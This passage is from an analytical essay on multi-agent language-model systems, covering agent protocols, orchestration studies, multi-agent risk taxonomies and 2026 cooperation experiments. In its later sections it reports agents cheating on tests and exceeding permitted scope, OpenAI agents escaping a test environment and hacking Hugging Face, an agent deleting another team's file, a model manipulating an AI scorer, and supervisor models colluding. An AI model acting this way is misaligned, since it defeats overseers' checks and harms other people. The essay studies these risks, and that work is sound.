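The authors attribute the missing guarantee to non-determinism, meaning that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness. That premise has become less important. Much of the remaining variation comes from the way servers group requests, which changes the order in which they add rounded numbers. An operator who controls the software can keep that order constant, with some loss of speed. But the objection also applies to repeatable models. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026)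 note in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* that small changes to a prompt can produce entirely different outputs. A model that always obeys one wording of "stop" may therefore ignore another.

La Malfa and colleagues suggest getting guarantees by pairing language models with formal planners, which search for a sequence of steps and can prove that it reaches the goal. The model would turn a vague request into a precise task for the planner to solve. This is the most promising proposal in the paper, and it is close to the symbolic AI that the doctoral centre favoured. *WybeCoder* (2026), in which language-model agents generate verified program code, shows that a similar pairing works in at least one field. The main weakness is that the model may misstate the task, in which case the planner will solve the wrong one.

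### Taking turns and talking

The third complaint is that language-model agents mostly work in a fixed sequence, or in parallel without affecting one another. Real agents often act asynchronously, each starting and finishing in its own time. If one agent sends data while another is still processing the previous batch, the second agent needs somewhere to store the new data or a way to tell the sender to wait. Two agents can also block each other for ever, for instance when each has reserved one of two items that both need. Computer scientists have studied such problems for decades, and the group wants frameworks in which agents act asynchronously by default.

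They found 22 papers that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous agents, and they mention for reference a reading list of more than 1,400 articles. They did not classify those articles, so the two figures can't be used to calculate what share of the literature deals with the subject. The 22 also look like an undercount. Although the search ran into 2025, 20 of the papers date from 2023 and none from 2025, and the list omits a 2024 paper on asynchronous tool use that they cite elsewhere.

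A later test supports their description of the systems, though not their count. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), researchers searched 600 of the traces from Cemri and colleagues for one type of fault that arises when agents act on shared data at the same time, and found none. Agents that take turns can hardly cause such a fault, so the study by Cemri and colleagues does not show how often asynchronous agents would fail. The 2026 paper's detector also shows that work on the problem has begun.

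La Malfa and colleagues object to natural language between agents because it takes a lot of computation to generate and is ambiguous. For example, "A car is coming" can be information or a warning. They prefer languages from the 1990s such as KQML, in which each message has a label, such as "ask" or "tell", that shows what the sender is doing.

Their theoretical account of this is mistaken. They call "the sky is blue" an illocutionary act with no intended effect on the hearer, "a train is passing" a perlocutionary act intended to warn, and "please open the window" a performative. They cite the philosopher J. L. Austin, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* defines his terms differently. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, such as stating, warning or promising, so all three examples are illocutionary. A perlocutionary act consists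 in the effects of saying it. For example, a warning about thin ice may persuade one person to keep away and encourage another to take the risk. "Performative" belongs to an earlier distinction, between doing something with words and stating something, which Austin examined and probably meant to undermine. An essay in *CONVERSATIONS 4* gives some support to the train example, since it counts the speaker's aim as part of the perlocutionary side and a person who warns aims to affect the hearer, but warning is still an illocutionary act.

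The slip does not damage the practical argument. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and a label would settle which. But Austin also separated misfires, in which the act fails because the speaker uses the wrong words or has no standing to perform it, from abuses, in which the speaker performs it insincerely, and labels do not prevent abuses. A protocol can reject a malformed message or one from an unauthorised sender, but it cannot detect whether an agent that sends a valid promise means to keep it, which is the problem that the 2005 roadmap called "perhaps insurmountable".

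### The new protocols

La Malfa and colleagues want open protocols with security, identity and trust built in, so that each developer does not have to add them. They cited one such initiative, Google's Agent to Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents on different platforms exchange messages, files and progress updates on long tasks. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which instead connects a model to tools and data. It has since handed MCP over to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott and colleagues, 2026).

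These protocols have made the complaint about natural language partly outdated. Sander and colleagues compared nine of them and found that every agent-to-agent protocol could carry structured data as well as conversation. Two let agents negotiate a message format while they communicate. One is Agora, from Oxford researchers including Samuele Marro, a co-author of the position paper.

Security and identity have advanced further than trust. The Agent Network Protocol, for example, has a layer for authentication and encryption. But Sander and colleagues list privacy and policy enforcement as open gaps, and none of the five features they use to classify protocols concerns an agent's record of keeping promises. They chose their sample of protocols in mid-2025, so newer versions may do better.

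MCP also lacks the older field's "artifacts", shared objects that enforce their own rules. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares them with MCP's tools. A shared document, for instance, could let one agent lock a section while it writes and make every other agent wait. A language model usually reads a tool's description and works out when and how to use it. Bădică and colleagues consider this more flexible but harder to predict and verify.

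### Emergence without a measure

The fourth and last claim is that researchers describe emergent behaviour without measuring it. They let a simulated town or a society of Minecraft players run for a long time, then report whatever seems interesting. La Malfa and colleagues looked at more than 60 papers that mention emergence and found that only a few define a clear metric. They do not give the number or explain what counted as clear, so another researcher could not easily check the result. The weakness is real, though, because any surprising conversation can qualify as emergence if nobody has said in advance what would count. The metanorm experiments avoided this problem because the researchers could count the runs in which a norm collapsed.

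The group asks for a definition of emergence that evidence could refute, and sketches one. Suppose agents have the goal of maximising productivity. If one of them finds a way to cheat on the measure of productivity, its behaviour still relates to the original goal. If the system develops a new goal, that is a different kind of emergence. This distinction is useful for safety, and the second case resembles what Luck had earlier called autonomy, the self-generation of goals.

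The paper then matches the two cases to weak emergence, which can be derived from the underlying system, and strong emergence, which requires new laws. This seems mistaken, because a new goal in a group of programs would still result from the programs and their inputs, however hard it was to foresee, and so would also be weak emergence.

### The case for orchestration

Many agent builders would reply that they do not need social agents. A company that automates its own work owns all the agents and gives them one goal. It can write the order of steps in ordinary code, have an orchestrator check each result, and wait for better models to fix the remaining errors. Negotiation would only add cost and unpredictability.

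The best evidence for this view is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Google and MIT compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator that checked results. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, which suggests that better models leave less for a team to do. The study's statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation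 in performance, but it predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it.

Other work from 2026 mostly reaches similar conclusions. The review of earlier studies in *ToMAS* finds that simpler designs generally perform better when costs are equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* concludes that anyone who proposes a team of agents for serving users should have to show that it outperforms a single agent. *WybeCoder* is an exception. Its team of agents divides a proof into smaller goals, and it kept using extra computation effectively up to about 1,200 model calls, compared with about 22 for agents working in sequence.

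Orchestration is also quick to build. Renney and colleagues, most of whom work for a consultancy, had three systems in telecommunications security, heritage management and customer service ready for pilots within a month. But the models' variable behaviour made it hard to turn the prototypes into finished products, so simple workflows had not solved the reliability problem.

La Malfa and colleagues present the builders' view fairly but do little to rebut it. They argue that an orchestrator which is itself a language model may fail to track which agent did what, and that many real situations do not fit into a sequence of turns. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which two models swapped roles and got stuck in endless exchanges, though a builder could take that as a reason for tighter control. For a company that owns all its agents, the builders have the stronger argument on present evidence.

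A stronger answer would start with who owns the agents. Kim and colleagues gave all the agents in a team the same task and controlled every one of them. An orchestrator needs that kind of authority. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can share an orchestrator only if both owners accept one, and even then each owner may want its agent to withhold information from the orchestrator.

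## Whether safe agents make a safe group

Agents with different owners can each serve their own user perfectly and together leave all the users worse off. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose two people each have an assistant that can either do this or book only one restaurant. The table below shows how many points one user gains from each combination of choices.

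| | The other assistant reserves one table | The other assistant reserves everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Own assistant reserves one table** | 3 | 0 |
| **Own assistant reserves everywhere** | 5 | 1 |

Reserving everywhere gets the user 5 points instead of 3 if the other assistant reserves one table, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also reserves everywhere. Two loyal assistants will therefore both reserve everywhere, and each user gets 1 point when both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which reserving one table counts as cooperating and reserving everywhere as defecting. Neither assistant has lied, disobeyed or malfunctioned, and a tester who examined either one alone would find that it got its user the best available result. So at least in principle, good behaviour by each agent does not guarantee a good outcome for the group. This is one of the two inferences Luck's case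 rests on.

The usual remedies change the interaction rather than the assistants. If restaurants catch every hoarder and impose a penalty worth more than 2 points, hoarding is no longer the better choice. Repetition can also help. Suppose each assistant cooperates until the other hoards, then always hoards. With an even chance of meeting again after each round, they play two rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth 6 points to each. Hoarding from the start is also worth 6, with 5 points in the first round and an average of 1 point from later rounds. If they are any more likely to meet again, cooperation is the better choice, provided they can recognise each other.

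A developer could instead train assistants to consider other diners. But a considerate assistant that competes with a hoarder gets its user nothing, so users would have a reason to switch to a less considerate one.

### How groups fail

Hammond and his 43 co-authors wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, though not all of them endorse every claim in it. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains and avoid conflict. The report divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

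Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works well where everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

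In the report, conflict means any case in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none, as in the restaurant dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

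The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely:

| Factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide what they know, and a deal that would suit both sides falls through |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads to the agents that rely on it |
| Selection pressures | Users choose agents that win at other people's expense |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop, like the two Amazon pricing bots that priced a textbook at $24 million |
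| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires a goal or ability that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker splits a forbidden task between models that would each fail at the whole |

The evidence for these factors is uneven. For the last one, Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which single models produced vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts, while a capable model and a weaker one without safeguards together did so in 43%. They knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents. Their evidence on language models comes from 2023 and 2024 systems, which are now far out of date.

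Whether more capable agents make a group safer depends on the type of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because agents will get better at pursuing goals that still clash with what people want. If they are right, waiting for better models, as many agent builders would prefer, makes sense for a company whose agents share one goal, but not for a market, where agents have competing goals.

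### Two experiments from 2026

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether newer models will help another agent when helping leaves them worse off. Each agent chooses from several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a small task worth 0.35 points. It can then post a warning.

In one version, a scripted partner ensured that the team succeeded if the tested model helped and failed if it did not. Success was worth 1 point, and Malenfant varied the model's share of it. Helping left the model better off only if that share was greater than 0.35 plus the fee, or 0.45 with a fee of 0.10.

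Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would leave it 0.05 points worse off, and always helped when it would be 0.05 points better off. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. But when helping left them worse off, Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46.3% of the time and Fable 5 97.9%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

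The order reversed when Malenfant removed the scripted partners and let the models play the whole game. At a fee of 0.15, Sol paid to help in 98.9% of cases and Fable 5 in 5.6%, although a pair in which both helped would have scored more than a pair in which neither did. Fable 5's teams never succeeded at any fee. The incentives also differed between the two versions, so the change of partners may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, anyone who used the scripted test to choose the more helpful model for the full game would have chosen the wrong one.

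Scores for the whole team can mislead too. When an automatic method rewrote the instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 to improve its results, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the model paid for the hidden fact in 0.3% of cases, down from 51.1%. The new instructions exploited a pattern in the game, in which the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, success fell to zero.

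Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, studied a larger group of 104 agents, including a few extremists with instructions never to change their position. In a simulated financial crisis, one extremist moved the group's average answer 2.80 points towards its view on a seven-point scale, and ten extremists moved it 2.83 points.

Ten times as many extremists made almost no difference, which is suspicious. Chen and colleagues compared the final answers with a survey taken before the agents interacted, but had no control group that discussed the crisis without extremists. Agents that read about mortgage defaults for several rounds might become alarmed anyway, so the result does not show that one extremist can sway a hundred others.

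Their test of the prisoner's dilemma is better because it has such a control group. It used the same payoffs as the restaurant example, over five rounds. Among agents running on GPT-5.5, cooperation fell from 95.4% without extremists to 83.0% with a few extremists, which always defected. If there were five extremists, as in most of the study, their own defections account for less than 5 points of the fall, so the other agents must have cooperated less too. Some of the other agents' defections may be justified retaliation, which is how agents sustain a norm in the metanorm games. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff dropped by more than 30% to 1.54, much closer to the 1 point for mutual defection than to the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

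The choice of model also made a large difference. In a simulated election with five extremists, the average shift was between 2.8 and 2.9 points for three of the models but only 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This scenario also lacked a proper control group, but the four models can be compared with each other because they all faced the same conditions.

### The case for concentrating on the model

Differences between models support the view that safety work should concentrate on single models. An agent that cheats when it works alone is unsafe in any group, and no marketplace rule will make it honest. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the rates among 20 models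 ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Switching from the worst of these models to the best would probably reduce cheating more than most rules for groups could.

Cheating may also be a sign that a model will misbehave more seriously. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes this claim, and there is some evidence for it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also mentions that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

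A low rate of cheating is less reassuring in a large group. If 100 agents each do one task and each has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 55%. At a rate of 62.8%, that chance reaches 95% with only three agents. Copies of one model may well cheat in the same situations, and then the group would cheat less often but with more agents cheating at once.

Some of the cheating in Gray Swan's test harms others. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Better training could prevent this. But the two restaurant assistants don't break any rules or fool a scoring system, so they could have a perfect record on such a test and still hoard tables.

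Research on single models cannot leave groups until later, even though Hammond and colleagues accept that making even one advanced system safe is an unsolved problem and that groups are strictly more complicated. Several leading proposals for controlling a single powerful model use a second model to supervise it, and these fail if the two collude. The report's own small experiment shows the problem, although both models it used are now old. In 4% of cases, a model that had read about such attacks tried to manipulate an AI that was scoring its work. It never did so when it was told that the scorer was human.

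A well-behaved model is necessary but not enough for safety when agents serve different people. How much this gap matters in practice depends on how many agents deal with strangers, and in controlled company systems that number may still be small.

### Whether the older toolkit fits

In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) defend the use of norms, roles and formal protocols from the 1990s and 2000s, tools that someone could doubt even while accepting that groups need study. They list ten ideas from multi-agent research and judge that current agentic AI lacks or rarely uses six, including norms, negotiation and reputation, and has only weak versions of the other four. They concede that their field has failed to communicate its work.

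One of their examples shows what a formal protocol can add. A man wants to avoid a visitor, so his assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. He wants an answer only if the host's assistant already has the information, and doesn't want it to ask the visitor and explain who wants to know. Older agent languages have separate message types for requesting information the other agent already has and for asking it to find out, while an assistant that receives the question in ordinary English has to guess which is meant.

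According to Dignum and Dignum, the underlying problem is that a language model always produces some action, even when none is suitable. If asked to arrange a meeting with someone who is busy, it may arrange one with somebody else. In a group, other agents may then act on the mistake before anyone notices, and people have to work out which actions to undo. Dignum and Dignum suggest having a traditional agent set the goal and check the result, while a language model handles the practical details. This is sensible where someone can state the right result in advance, but they support it with examples rather than a comparison of working systems.

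Wooldridge (2026) supports the older field more cautiously in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, a keynote for AAMAS, the field's main conference. In the abstract, the Oxford professor wrote that language models had "given new life to our old dream" of expert programs that solve problems together. His example was DeepMind's co-Scientist, whose structure he considered exactly what researchers had envisaged decades ago. He also asked which lessons carry over, but did not answer in the abstract. An orchestrator can manage a team of experts working on one problem, so the example has little bearing on Luck's concern with agents that have different owners.

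Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, reply to the 2025 position paper by name. They agree with its criticisms but do not accept that following established principles more closely is enough. Older learning agents started with no knowledge and learned social behaviour by interacting, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about human society before it interacts with another agent. Ferrarotti and colleagues therefore want to study how this prior knowledge and the situation together shape behaviour, much as psychologists study the combined effect of personality and circumstances. They cite an experiment in which groups of models developed a shared bias that no model had individually.

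This reply does not fully answer Luck's argument. Ferrarotti and colleagues mainly contrast language models with agents that learn by trial and error, and say less about the explicit norms and contracts that Luck worked on. They also present their approach as an extension of the older theory. Knowing how agents are likely to behave would help a designer choose norms, but someone still has to choose and enforce them.

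However, they describe a property of language models that makes enforcement difficult. A model usually retains what it learns from an interaction only while the record remains in its context, the text it is currently working from. In Luck's simulations, an agent that lost points for breaking a norm changed its strategy for later rounds. A language-model agent that starts with a new context may have no record of its last punishment, so designers would have to store one or penalize its owner instead.

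### Can language models handle norms and trust?

Language models could remove one weakness of the older methods, which need people to write formal rules in advance, though people can rarely foresee every case. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, imagine a robot looking after a child under three, who asks for a large pair of scissors. The robot has general norms but no rule about scissors. It queries a language model, which identifies two norms the request would violate, and then queries it for an alternative. The robot offers to fetch safety scissors if the child's mother agrees, and stores the new rule for next time. This ability would be useful, but the paper only proposes it and does not test it.

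An agent can know a norm and still break it. The UK's AI Security Institute checked whether models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as going beyond the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated without being prompted to, and when asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Explicit rules were therefore not enough to stop even leading models from cheating.

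Luck's framework allows for this and relies on punishments as a deterrent. Malenfant's results suggest that punishments might work on some models. Sol and Nemotron responded to gains and losses almost exactly as the theory predicts, much like the "pressured" agent in Luck's framework, but Fable 5 hardly responded to the payoffs at all in the scripted version of the game. The payoffs in the game were explicit points, so the results don't show whether a fine on an agent's owner would influence the agent in the same way.

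The evidence on trust is thinner. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues gave four models a series of conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student, and asked them after each one how far the two trusted each other. GPT-4o sensibly described trust as growing when the student did good work and becoming strained when he missed a deadline without asking for help. In one answer, though, it attributed advice to the professor that he had not given. The four models are now old, and describing trust between two people is easier than the problem TRAVOS addressed, which was deciding which stranger to rely on when some of the references are false.

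### Luck and cooperative AI

The following comparison is based on the two sets of publications, not on anything Luck has said about cooperative AI. Hammond and colleagues call for institutions, collectively enforced norms and reputation systems, all of which appear in Luck's work. They also propose unique identifiers for agents, which would make it harder for an agent with a bad record to return under a new name.

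They go a little further than Luck, who asked where liability falls. They suggest that courts could use joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the whole loss from any one responsible party. The victim would not have to work out each party's share, but a court would still have to decide who was responsible for each agent.

They are more wary of commitments than the 2005 roadmap, which treated contracts mainly as a way to support trust. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. They think reputation carries less of this risk, because an agent has to keep accepting the losses from its threats to become known for them.

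Luck and his co-authors differ from Hammond and colleagues mainly in method. They usually start from an explicit norm, which people can read, monitor and sometimes use in a proof. Hammond and colleagues focus more on incentives and learning, for example by training agents to reward one another for cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), a seminar on governing groups of agents, has the same emphasis. It proposed five actions, which do not include proof: evaluate, identify, monitor, report and incentivise. The two approaches differ only in degree, since Luck's metanorm experiments also relied on learning and the foundation's report also discusses norms.

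Neither method is ready for today's agents. A proof about a norm does not show that a language model will follow that norm. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that methods for teaching agents to reward cooperation had not yet meaningfully transferred to language-model agents.

They disagree most clearly about inspecting agents. Hammond and colleagues hope that agents might come to trust one another by reading each other's code or simulating each other's behaviour, although they know of no practical application. In the 2005 roadmap, Luck and his co-editors doubted that even access to an agent's code would be enough to tell whether it is sincere.
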